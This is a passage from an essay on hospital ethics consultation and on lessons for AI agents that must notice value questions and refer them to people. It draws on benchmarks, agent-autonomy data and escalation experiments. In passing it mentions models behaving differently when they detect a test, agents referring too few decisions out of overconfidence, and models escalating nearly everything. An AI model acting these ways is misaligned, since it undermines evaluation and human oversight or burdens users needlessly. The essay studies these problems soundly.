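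The rule also requires a consultation to stop life support but not to continue it, so it doesn't cover patients whose team and family never raise the subject of stopping. Only 50 of the 1,150 patients had an advance directive, and 254 had expressed wishes about the end of life. For most of the others, somebody had to guess what they would have wanted, and the same is presumably true of patients for whom nobody proposed to stop. A hospital could treat both choices alike by requiring a review whenever life support passes a set number of days, whether the team favors stopping or continuing.

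### Software that reads the record

Software can apply a rule to every patient every night, and palliative care already has systems that do something like this. *Improving the delivery of palliative care through predictive modeling and healthcare informatics* describes a model, trained on the electronic records of 68,349 hospital stays in 2017, that predicts which patients need a palliative care consultation. The model was connected to the hospital's data systems so that staff could contact the care team of a patient it identified.

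Anyone building an ethics version would have to decide what the software should predict. Training adjusts a program until its predictions match the labels on thousands of past records. The easiest label to get is whether the patient had an ethics consultation. But suppose that 50 of 1,000 past patients merited a review and clinicians referred 10 of them. The other 40 would be labeled as not needing one. Software that matched these labels perfectly would score 100% in testing and miss the same 40 patients the clinicians missed. It would predict which cases people refer, which are mostly those with an open conflict.

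Software trained on past consultation records would also copy differences in whom clinicians refer. Olszewski and colleagues compared 209 patients who had an ethics consultation between 2008 and 2019 with 836 similar patients who did not. Relias Media's *Patients' Race, Insurance Status Affect Likelihood of Ethics Consult* reports that Black and Hispanic patients, those using Spanish for their care, and those with public insurance or none were significantly more likely to have had one. Olszewski wondered whether these patients really faced more ethical dilemmas or whether the clinical teams were biased. In either case, the software would flag these patients more often, and its output would look like a neutral measurement.

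Death within a year is another easy label, and some palliative care models use it, but it would be a poor substitute for the need for an ethics consultation. It would identify many patients facing hard decisions, but it would miss the old man whose mitts the staff renew every morning, or a healthy patient who signs a consent form she doesn't understand.

A better label would come from people reading a random sample of records, most of them from patients nobody had referred, and marking the cases that deserved a review. This is slow. If 5% of patients merit a review, readers have to go through 1,000 records to find 50 examples, and they won't always agree on what counts as an ethical problem. Alternatively, experts can write the criteria without using past cases. In a trial plan listed in Veeva's *The effect of proactive clinical ethics consultations on end of life care*, a panel of experts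 agrees on criteria for a screening rule through repeated rounds of questions. The researchers then randomly assign intensive care patients to proactive consultation or to consultation on request.

A language model could apply written criteria to a patient's free-text notes without being trained on past referrals. It might find a refusal of dialysis in a three-year-old letter that a busy doctor would not open. It would miss anything nobody wrote down, such as a patient telling a resident that he had had enough.

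### How many flags would be right?

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when few patients merit a review. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 admitted patients merit one, and the rule flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. It would then flag 40 patients who merit a review and 95 who don't.

| | Merits review | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
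| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are correct, or about 30%. The rule wrongly flags only one in ten patients without a problem, but there are so many of these patients that they make up most of the flags. If the rule caught all 50 patients with a problem and raised just as many false alarms, only 34% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would help far more, since 40 of 59 flags (68%) would then be correct.

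At a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the original rule would raise 2,700 flags, more than seven a day. If each took an hour to look into, the work would occupy more than one full-time ethicist, not counting the consultations themselves. The typical American service, which handles three cases a year, could not do this. A hospital that added such a rule would have to hire staff, and in supply-sensitive care, where use rises with capacity, the extra cases would not by themselves show need.

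A short second check would make the number of full reviews manageable. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on each of the 135 flags, keeps 90% of the correct ones and discards 90% of the wrong ones. About 46 patients would then get a full review, and 36 of them, almost four in five, would merit it. The checking would take about 22 hours and would miss four patients the rule had correctly flagged.

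Using the rule only where ethical questions are common also helps. On the New York rounds where two hospitalists looked for ethical issues, 29% of patients had one. At that rate, the same rule would raise 303 flags per 1,000 patients, and 232 of them (77%) would be correct. But the teams there had already noted the issue in about five of every six affected patients. If the rule caught noted and unnoted issues equally well, only about 36 of the 303 flags would identify an issue the team had not noted. Flags for issues already noted might still help if the team had not acted on them.

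### Ignored alerts and resentful doctors

Hospital software already interrupts doctors with warnings, and a doctor who finds that seven of every ten ethics alerts are pointless will soon close them without reading. If attendings acted on one correct alert in four, the rule in the invented example would help 10 of the 50 patients who merit a review, which is no better than clinicians did alone in the training records example. Sending alerts to the attending also means the attending must still judge whether outside help is needed, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Sending them to the ethics service avoids this, but the consultant then arrives on the ward uninvited.

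Some doctors will resent mandatory consultation. James Kirkpatrick of the University of Washington says in *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* that hospitals generally let clinicians decide when to consult other specialists, and that it makes little sense to standardize ethics consultation more than coronary angiography. He would teach clinicians when ethics consultation can help, without requiring them to request it. Tim Lahey, now at the University of Vermont, worries that clinicians will see ethicists as outsiders "who police people or add inefficiency".

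The comparison with angiography is weaker than it looks, because a cardiologist helps the doctor reach a shared goal, while some compulsory consultations exist to check the doctor's judgment about the goal itself. When a patient can't speak and has no relatives, nobody else in the room can object. David Hwang, a neurologist at Yale and one of Neal's coauthors, describes a family that wants aggressive treatment after a devastating brain injury. One doctor would call ethics at once, and another would decide that treatment is not an option and leave the family to consider a legal fight. A compulsory consultation makes the family's position depend less on which doctor is on duty.

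Clinicians seem to accept mandatory consultation more easily when it covers few situations and they have helped to choose them. Lahey's hospital requires a consultation when a patient considers an abortion at 22 weeks of pregnancy or later, and the ethicists asked clinicians for their views while drafting the rule. A fixed trigger can also spare people embarrassment. If a rule brings in a consultant because a patient has spent ten days on a ventilator, the attending does not have to admit to needing help, and no nurse has to bypass the attending.

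A hospital that adopts a rule can check whether it works with fairly little effort. For each flag, the service would record whether there was a question to settle and whether anything changed. It would also review a small random sample of unflagged patients to estimate how many the rule misses. In the invented example, 10 of the 865 unflagged patients merited a review, so a sample of 100 would contain about one of them. To get a usable estimate, a service would have to keep sampling for a year or more, or sample mainly from wards where problems are more common.

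## Do AI systems notice ethical questions and ask about them?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model reading hospital records could catch a problem that is not on any written list of criteria only if it noticed the ethical question itself and brought it to a person. Recent models do fairly well when asked to list what matters morally in a written case, but those tests don't show whether the models would raise such matters unasked. The most detailed figures on how often AI systems stop to ask a person come from software work, where the questions are mostly about methods and missing facts.

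Researchers disagree about whether "moral competence" is the right term for software. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the strong sense of the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack. The tests described here need only a weaker sense, in which a model notices a feature of a case if its output mentions that feature.

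### Tidy cases and cluttered ones

Most tests give the model a case that its writer has already simplified. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the writer keeps only the relevant details, picks verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and usually ends with a question that demands a choice. The writer has then already identified most of what the model would need to notice, as in the written cases used to test clinicians.

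The researchers ran one experiment with tidy cases and one with cluttered ones. In the first, they gave twelve published cases to six models and 22 members of the public, and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one on each task. The researchers used these choices to score each model relative to the public's answers.

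The second experiment used new cases that could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite them without morally loaded language and with the relevant features mixed in among irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy picked the best twelve. Models and professional philosophers both answered these cases, and 586 people compared the answers.

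The table covers the first task, finding the morally relevant features. It shows the chance, calculated from the published scores, that a rater would prefer the model's answer to one from a member of the public, so 50% means raters would favor neither.

| Model | Tidy cases | Cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
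| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, and the direction is clear enough, since four models beat the public on tidy cases and none did on cluttered ones. But the gaps are modest. Even the weakest model would still win about four comparisons in ten. The second experiment also compared seven competitors with the public on five tasks, so one or two of the 35 results would look significant by chance. Claude's result is too strong to explain that way, but DeepSeek's might not be.

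For each case, the researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers, which is a fairly high standard. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the drop by itself. However, different people wrote the human answers in the second experiment, and if their answers were better, every model would have seemed to get worse.

The judges' verdicts were also noisy. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of raters chose the same answer in each comparison. But each comparison had only about nine raters, so on average about 64% would have chosen the same answer even if they had all picked at random. The raters were members of the public, so an answer that raised a point most people overlook may have earned no credit. This could be one reason the philosophers scored no better than anyone else.

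### A more hopeful result on newer models

The six models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding irrelevant material. The added material was an emotional short story before the case, extra detail within it, or an unrelated chat.

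The researchers reasoned that a model that tracks what matters should produce much the same list with or without the clutter. They used a program that turns text into numbers to score the similarity of the two lists on a scale from −1 to 1, but nobody judged whether the lists were right. The clean and cluttered lists scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, depending on the model, compared with a baseline of 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but the researchers think the content mostly did not.

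A much smaller and weaker model scored at or near the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a model that loses track of the case. It is less clear whether it can detect a model that misses one important feature. Suppose a clean list has ten features and the cluttered list keeps nine of them. If those nine score 0.86 each and the missing one scores 0.61 against its nearest match, the average is 0.835, still far above the floor. In the case of the woman who had refused dialysis in writing, the missing feature could be her refusal. A score above the floor therefore shows little more than that both lists are about the same case.

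Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score perfectly on stability by giving the same bland list for every case while noticing nothing. They treat stability as necessary for moral sensitivity but not enough to show it, and recommend occasionally checking the quality of the answers on the same cases.

The two studies also made noticing hard in different ways. The 2025 experiment removed morally loaded language from the cases. The 2026 study built its cases from a dictionary of moral words, favored those that scored highest on it, and then added clutter around them. Both results could be right, because a model may do well when the important fact is in plain moral language and poorly when it isn't. The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). Kilov and colleagues contrast that paper's conclusion with their own more optimistic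 one.

The results also may not apply to the latest models. The 2026 study doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began rolling out in July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Newer models will probably list features at least as well, but a better list may not help much if nobody asks for one.

### Noticing without being asked

In both studies, the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features. A doctor would more likely ask a model to summarize the patient's record. For example, the kidney specialist might ask for a summary before starting dialysis on the 82-year-old woman, whose refusal is one paragraph in a three-year-old letter among hundreds of pages of test results. A summary that omitted her refusal would be inadequate, even if the same model would have put it first when asked for the ethical issues.

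Researchers who study clinicians have the same difficulty, so Ineichen and colleagues hid the purpose of their test. Hiding the purpose should be easier with a model. A researcher can give the model the record and a routine task, check whether the output mentions the refusal, and repeat the test hundreds of times with the letter in different places.

The cases in these studies were also not clinical. The 2025 cases were mostly dilemmas between people who know each other, because the researchers were interested in everyday moral advice. The 2026 cases covered professional and social life as well, but they were short stories, which are far easier to read than hospital records. Kilov and colleagues caution that skill at analyzing written cases doesn't show how a model would act in practice.

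The 2025 study found that, on tidy cases, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at naming further information that would matter to the judgment. Gemini 1.5 Flash still had an advantage on cluttered cases. This ability is useful for asking for help when a fact is missing, such as whether the patient has a living relative, but less useful when the question is about values.

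### How often do agents stop to ask?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, change files or send messages. It may stop for a person because a rule requires it or because the model itself asks something. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, does both. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists the actions that need the user's permission, which include running commands, editing files and reading files outside the folder where the agent started. These prompts depend on the type of event and not on anyone's doubt, like a rule that an ethicist be called after five days in intensive care. The model also asks for clarification as needed.

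Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on the second kind of stop from about 500,000 Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table shows the most common reasons it stopped.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
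|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these categories is a conflict of values, but some may include value questions. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to write a program that fills cancelled appointments. The agent might ask whether to offer them to whoever has waited longest or to whoever can arrive soonest. Anthropic's classification would probably count this as a choice between approaches, but it is also a question about fairness to patients who work or live far away.

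The agent might also pick one option without asking, and then the figures would not include the question. Counts of ethics consultations similarly omit questions that clinicians settle without requesting a consultation.

Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but it doesn't show that an agent asks often enough. For example, if an agent asked in 5% of simple tasks and 12% of complex ones, but a person's decision was needed in 2% and 30% respectively, the agent would ask too often on simple tasks and raise at most 40% of the decisions that needed a person on complex ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check its work.

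Users become less inclined to approve each step as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching. That may be true, but users have to notice a problem before they interrupt. If the program quietly favors patients who live near the clinic, a user watching for errors in the code will have no reason to step in.

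*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on interviews with software practitioners about permissions and a follow-up survey. How closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and on time and fatigue. They also cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, and approving or rejecting a single command doesn't settle either question. A user can permit an agent to edit a file without having considered the choice the edit involves.

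These findings cover programmers, who can usually undo a mistake. On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, nearly half of actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Retrieving patients' medical records was among the riskier groups of actions, but Anthropic's data on why agents stop come only from the programming tool.

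*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to assess agents, recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests as well as how well it performs. This measure would be more informative about value questions if some test tasks contained such questions and others did not. Otherwise, an agent that asks about everything would look the same as one that asks about the right things.

### What developers tell their models to do

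Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also warns against checking in more than a simple task needs and against lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concern but should respect the user's decision on matters within the user's purview. Anthropic mostly relies on Claude's judgment in gray areas.

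Anthropic prefers judgment to strict rules partly because a model trained to follow even a narrow rule may learn something broader from it. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, even when this did the person no good, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping. Similarly, a model trained to refer every ethical question to someone else might learn to avoid responsibility, much as a doctor can use an ethics committee to avoid it.

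But Anthropic accepts that rules make sense when errors are severe or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Both conditions plausibly hold when a decision would end or prolong the life of a patient who can't speak. So the document's reasoning allows for a fixed rule in such cases, where many hospitals have one.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own hard safety rules come first, then instructions from companies that build on its models, which generally come before the user's. When the instructions don't cover a detail, an agent should fill it in while controlling side effects, for example by avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, and should weigh this against finishing the task quickly.

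OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make such guidance unnecessary because, it says, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. It also doesn't want its models to follow or ignore instructions based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be deciding what is moral for everyone who uses them.

OpenAI gives an example of how this applies to raising ethical questions unasked, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer provides the plan, and OpenAI considers it a violation to insist on discussing the ethics of selling tobacco first. This is sensible, since anyone starting a tobacco company knows that tobacco is harmful. But the kidney specialist does not know about the refusal in the old letter, so a model that mentions the letter would be supplying a missing fact rather than lecturing. In its guidance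 on programming, Anthropic supports this kind of help by telling Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix.

Both documents are mainly about the people who give the model instructions. In a hospital, those people would usually be doctors or nurses, but the patient's or surrogate's values should often decide. An agent that stops to ask the doctor may therefore be asking the wrong person. Anthropic does tell Claude to consider the interests and wellbeing of people it is not working for, but Claude could weigh a patient's interests without finding out what she would choose.

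These documents describe what the companies intend, and both companies say that their models sometimes fall short. OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. It last announced changes in August 2026, including a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI has also published test scenarios, and it reports that its models follow the Model Spec more closely over time. A model that raised the ethics of the tobacco business unasked would presumably score lower on such a test, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that models raise more of the ethical questions their users have missed.

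## Which lessons from hospitals apply to AI systems that must refer value questions?

Hospitals' experience with ethics consultation suggests five lessons for designers of AI systems that must refer value questions. Others have already suggested that AI systems should refer hard questions to people. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on aligning AI systems with human values, suggests building agents that recognize ethical dilemmas and defer to people. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes machines that recognize hard choices and then bring in a person. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, imagines machines that apply the rules people have settled and "kick the hard cases back to us".

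Computer scientists also study when a program should pass a case to a human expert, a problem they call "learning to defer". *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) draws on that research, but not on clinical ethics, to test language models. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* describes referral in the opposite direction, with clinicians asking AI for ethical advice. The lessons below are inferred from hospital findings and have not been tested on AI systems.

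### Disagreement should not be the only trigger

More than half of the American doctors whom DuVal and colleagues interviewed about their requests for ethics consultation had made the request because of conflict or distress. An AI system that waited for someone to object would probably do worse than those doctors, because it often talks with only one person, while a ward has doctors, nurses and relatives, any of whom may disagree.

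Suppose a man asks an AI agent to arrange the sale of his mother's house while she recovers from a stroke. He has legal power to act for her, the price is good, and the agent gets the paperwork right. In one of the emails the agent reads for the sale, the mother tells her sister that she intends to go home. The son is satisfied and the agent has finished its task, so nobody in the conversation will object.

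Studdert and Mello (2003) studied patients with long stays in intensive care and found that the odds of a dispute between team and family over life support were about half as high when the patient had a spouse. A spouse may know what the patient wanted, which leaves less to argue about. But doctors presumably face similar decisions about ventilators for married and unmarried patients, so the number of disputes partly reflects which family members are involved.

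Designers could therefore base referrals on features of the decision. The sale of the house, for example, is hard to undo and mainly affects someone outside the conversation, and there is evidence that she wants something else. Conflict should remain a trigger too, because it is easy to detect and usually means that people's values differ. The *Core Competencies 3rd edition draft* from ASBH, the professional body for ethics consultants, likewise covers questions about "uncertainty or conflict", although conflict prompts many more requests than uncertainty does.

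But a system that raises ethical questions when nobody has complained can become a nuisance, and it may impose its developer's values on its users. For this reason, OpenAI tells its models not to insist on discussing the ethics of a tobacco business. The objection is strong when users are deciding about their own lives. A woman who wants help leaving a safe job to paint, for example, doesn't need a referral. The objection is much weaker when the decision will affect someone who hasn't been consulted.

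### Noticing a question and deciding to ask are separate skills

Making ethics consultation easy to request doesn't help when nobody notices the ethical question. The physician Howard Brody told American Medical News he wasn't sure anyone knew how to teach clinicians to spot an ethical problem that "doesn't have 'ethics' printed at the top of the page".

An AI system should refer a case when the chance that it will make a wrong value judgment if it goes ahead, multiplied by the harm from that mistake, is greater than the burden of asking a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of this rule for language models. They also show that a system that consistently overrates its own accuracy will refer too few cases, and that the losses grow with the size of the overestimate.

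Suppose that selling the house against the mother's wishes would be 200 times as bad as having to ask. The agent should then refer the sale whenever *p* is above 0.5%. If it notices her email, it might put *p* at 30%, far above that threshold. If it overlooks the email, the sale looks like any other, and it might put *p* at 0.1%, too low to justify asking.

The designer could make the agent more cautious, for example by treating the mistake as 2,000 times as bad as asking. The sale would then qualify for referral, because 0.001 × 2,000 = 2. But so would every routine sale. No threshold can pick out this one, because the agent estimates the same *p*, 0.1%, for all of them.

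DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments show how much the two skills can differ. The researchers gave eight language models cases in which people had already made a decision, such as whether to cancel a hotel booking or approve a loan. Each model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a person. The researchers usually also gave the model a "signal", a statement of how often a simple prediction rule was right in such cases.

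The models differed greatly in how readily they escalated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. In one test, the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should have escalated whenever its prediction was less than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the better choice in only 62% of cases. After the researchers trained it on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of case it had not been trained on.

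Then the researchers removed the signal. The trained model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, which tended to be too high. When mistakes were penalized four times as heavily as asking, it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. Training had taught it to use an estimate but not to make one. In these cases the models had to predict what someone had decided, and they could at least tell that there was something to predict. An agent that overlooks the mother's email has no reason to make an estimate.

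The researchers also gave six of the models dilemmas about which group of people a self-driving car should save, and the models escalated 68% to 100% of them. This is encouraging, but those dilemmas are obviously ethical. Some of the models also escalated almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B did so in the other tests even when the stated accuracy was high. The strongest current models were not among the eight tested.

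Another approach looks for disagreement inside the system. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that a system built to maximize a single score cannot recognize a hard choice, where neither option is better but the two are not equal. A score can only rank one option higher or make them equal. Jean-Paul Sartre described such a choice, faced by a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the two options had been exactly equal, a slightly better army posting would have settled the matter, but it probably wouldn't have.

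Wang suggests giving the system several scoring models that weigh its goals a little differently. If they all favor the same option, the system acts. If they disagree, the choice is hard. The table applies the idea to the house sale with two scoring models and invented scores out of 10. For money, selling scores 8 and waiting scores 3. For the mother's wishes, selling scores 1 and waiting scores 8 if the agent has noticed the email, but both score 5 if it has overlooked the email.

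| | 70% money, 30% her wishes | Equal weights | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email noticed | Sell (5.9 against 4.5) | Wait (5.5 against 4.5) | Refers the sale |
| Email overlooked | Sell (7.1 against 3.6) | Sell (6.5 against 4.0) | Sells the house |

The method detects the hard choice only if the agent has noticed the email. Wang presents the method as a concept, hasn't tested it, and concedes that the argument about scores doesn't apply directly to language models, which predict text.

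Better models may notice more value questions without special effort, which would make this lesson temporary. Designers can find out by testing noticing and referring separately. They can bury a value question in a routine task to see whether the agent notices it, and point the question out to see whether the agent refers it. An agent that misses the buried question needs help with noticing, while one that notices the question but does not refer it needs a better rule for asking.

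### Someone besides the decider must be able to refer

Few hospitals still give the attending physician a veto over ethics consultation. Other staff may notice problems the attending misses. Studdert and Mello found that nurses detected every type of conflict more often than physicians did, especially conflict within the team.

An AI agent that carries out a task and also decides whether to refer it has the same double role as an attending physician who can veto an ethics consultation. A designer could give a separate program the power to review the agent's work and refer cases. People affected by a decision should also have a way to raise it, so the mother could question the sale even though she never used the agent.

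The check could run while the agent works, since a check that ran only after the sale would find the email too late. The Catholic Health Association's *Embedding Clinical Ethics Upstream* (2016) similarly recommends that hospitals place staff with some ethics training in each unit, so that they can identify problems as close to the patient as possible.

If the checking program is a second copy of the agent's model, though, it may miss the same questions. Suppose each misses 40% of value questions. If their misses were unrelated, 16% of questions would get past both, but if they missed the same ones, 40% would, and the check would be useless. A night nurse can notice things the attending doesn't because she is at the bedside while the attending is asleep. The checking program would likewise add most if it had different material or a different task. For example, it might read only the mother's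 messages and list what she would object to, without knowing that her son wants to sell.

Formal permission to refer isn't enough either. Bosompim and colleagues cite research suggesting that the attending's power can make other staff think they need the attending's approval to request a consultation. The checking program would have the same weakness if it had to send its referrals through the agent, or if the user could switch it off for one awkward decision.

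Users may not trust an agent that reports them to someone else. A son who expects to be reported may stop giving the agent his mother's emails. Developers could reduce this problem by telling users in advance which kinds of decision get a second check, and by having the agent raise its concern with the user first. The agent could tell the son that his mother wrote that she intends to go home, and ask whether he has talked to her about the sale. If he did not know, the message alone could change his plans. Someone else would need to be involved only if he knew and wanted to sell anyway.

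### Fixed categories catch what judgment misses

Some hospitals require a consultation in certain situations, whatever the doctor thinks. The equivalent for an AI system is a list of decisions that always go to a person, such as ending treatment for someone who cannot speak or selling someone else's home.

The referral rule explains why this can work. When an agent has no good estimate of *p* for a particular case, its designer can use the average for cases of that kind. The agent then doesn't have to notice the problem itself, although people auditing past cases do. Suppose auditors read 500 house sales that agents had arranged for relatives, and found 10 in which the owner had wanted to keep the house. Then *p* is 0.02, and 0.02 × 200 = 4, so every such sale should go to a person. If they had found the problem in one sale in 1,000, the result would be 0.2 and the category wouldn't be worth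 having.

Referring every decision in a category produces false alarms. In the invented audit, 49 of every 50 referred sales would be fine, and people who approve 49 harmless sales in a row may not read the fiftieth carefully. The five-day rule that Andereck and colleagues tested in intensive care probably had the same problem. A category should therefore describe a type of decision that often goes wrong, and designers should drop the category if audits show that those decisions rarely do.

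Some decisions cannot wait for a person. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents. Fixed referral categories suit decisions that are slow and hard to undo, as most house sales are.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports a broader objection to frequent referral. It analyzes when a person should delegate decisions to an AI agent whose values may differ from their own. Delegating every decision makes sense only under very demanding conditions, including near-perfect alignment if their values differ. But an agent whose values are somewhat off may still be worth using if it can handle problems the person would never get to.

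Suppose a careful clerk sells 10 houses a year and never goes against an owner's wishes, while an agent sells 100 but gets three wrong. If a good sale counts as 1 and a wrong one as −20, the clerk scores 10 and the agent scores 97 − 60 = 37, so the agent is the better choice. If a wrong sale counts as −200, the agent scores 97 − 600 = −503. The argument for delegating is therefore strong where mistakes do little harm, and it leaves room for categories that always go to a person where mistakes do serious harm.

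### People stop asking when answers are slow, vague or poor

Some clinicians in the San Diego survey, *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, had used the ethics service and would not call it again. They wrote that an earlier consultation had been poor or had produced no specific recommendation. One wrote, "We will exhaust all other options before going to Ethics." Benjamin Wilfond, who directs a center for pediatric bioethics in Seattle, accepts in Relias Media's *Give clinicians good reasons to call for ethics consults* that bad experiences deter some people. Nobody knows how common this is, and the San Diego researchers couldn't count the comments.

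Hospitals can answer ethics questions faster. *When Clinicians Ask Urgent Ethical Questions, Time Is of the Essence* describes a hospital that used to rely on a committee of well-meaning staff, most of whom had no training in consultation and usually did not speak directly to the people involved in a case. The hospital now sends a team of two, who respond within 24 hours.

A slow ethics service can also reduce referrals from an AI agent. The agent doesn't get annoyed by the delay, but people decide how often it asks. A user who waits two days for an answer will look for the setting that turns referrals off. A developer who counts every unanswered referral as an unfinished task will train the next version to ask less often.

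An agent that followed the referral rule perfectly could also ask less often if its reviewers became careless. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's preference as the correct answer, which leaves out the chance, *q*, that the person asked is wrong. With *q* included, asking is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *p* is 10% and *L* is again 200 times *c*. With a careful reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.08 × 200 = 16 times *c*. With a reviewer who skims and is wrong 9.8% of the time, it avoids only 0.4 times *c*, so the agent should not ask. Referrals would then fall even though there were just as many value questions, and the developer might see this as an improvement.

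A company that wants its agents to refer more value questions should first make sure that someone competent is available to answer them. It should also decide what an agent does while it waits, usually whatever is easiest to undo. An agent selling a house, for example, could keep showing it to buyers without accepting an offer.

A fast, definite answer is not always a good one. Hospital ethics consultants often give a range of acceptable options, which is sometimes the honest answer. A range is still useful if the consultants also say who should choose from it.

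### Where the comparison with clinicians fails

Researchers can run an AI system on the same case with and without the mother's email, but a hospital can't repeat a patient's stay to make that comparison. Repeated runs can also catch some of what a single run misses. If the agent notices the email in 60% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%.

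If an AI agent misses an email that raises a value question every time, repeating the task won't help, and every copy of the agent will miss similar emails. In a hospital, a different doctor on the evening shift may ask a question that the first one didn't. But because the copies are alike, one correction can reach all of them at once, whereas hospitals have to teach each new group of residents.

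Auditing AI systems is difficult partly because, as in the studies of morning rounds, someone has to decide which unraised questions count as missed. A model may also behave differently if the material reveals that it is a test. Auditors can reduce this risk by using records of real tasks.

The reasons for not asking differ too. Doctors may hold back out of pride or fear of judgment, but a model has no professional reputation to protect. How often it asks depends on its training and instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a set of worked examples to change how often one model asked, while hospitals have spent decades trying to change the habits of attending physicians.

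A company whose product interrupts people with questions may lose customers to one whose product doesn't, so commercial pressure could discourage referrals, as pride does in hospitals. A company that fears lawsuits has the opposite incentive, to refer everything and leave the blame with the user. Neither incentive depends much on whether a question needs someone else's judgment.

### Who decides after a referral?

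An ethics consultant normally only advises. An AI agent that refers a value question can also ask for advice and then continue, but more often it would stop and let a person decide.

Chang has an argument for handing hard choices over to people. She calls the options in a hard choice "on a par" and thinks it is never acceptable to settle such a choice by tossing a coin. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her view that people settle hard choices by committing to one option, that this commitment makes the option more valuable, and that machines can never commit in this way.

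If the mother is torn between going home and living near her son, on Chang's view her choosing home is part of what makes it the right place for her. Even a well-advised agent could not make that choice for her, because it would not be committing anything of its own.

However, many of the cases that most need a referral are not hard in this sense. The 82-year-old woman's written refusal of dialysis should normally have settled her case, but the people deciding didn't know about it. A machine that referred only choices between options on a par would miss cases like hers. It would also need to check who is entitled to decide and whether that person has the facts.

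Handing over a decision also carries a risk that asking for advice does not, because the person who decides may know only what the agent has written. A doctor who receives an ethicist's advice already knows the patient. If the agent asks the son to approve a sale at a good price, he will probably approve it, so the agent should pass on the email itself and not just a summary.

### A thousand referrals a day

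American hospitals perform about 68,000 ethics consultations a year, or about 186 a day. An AI service that handled a million conversations a day and referred 0.1% of them would make 1,000 referrals a day, more than five times the hospitals' total. It would match that total by referring about one conversation in 5,400.

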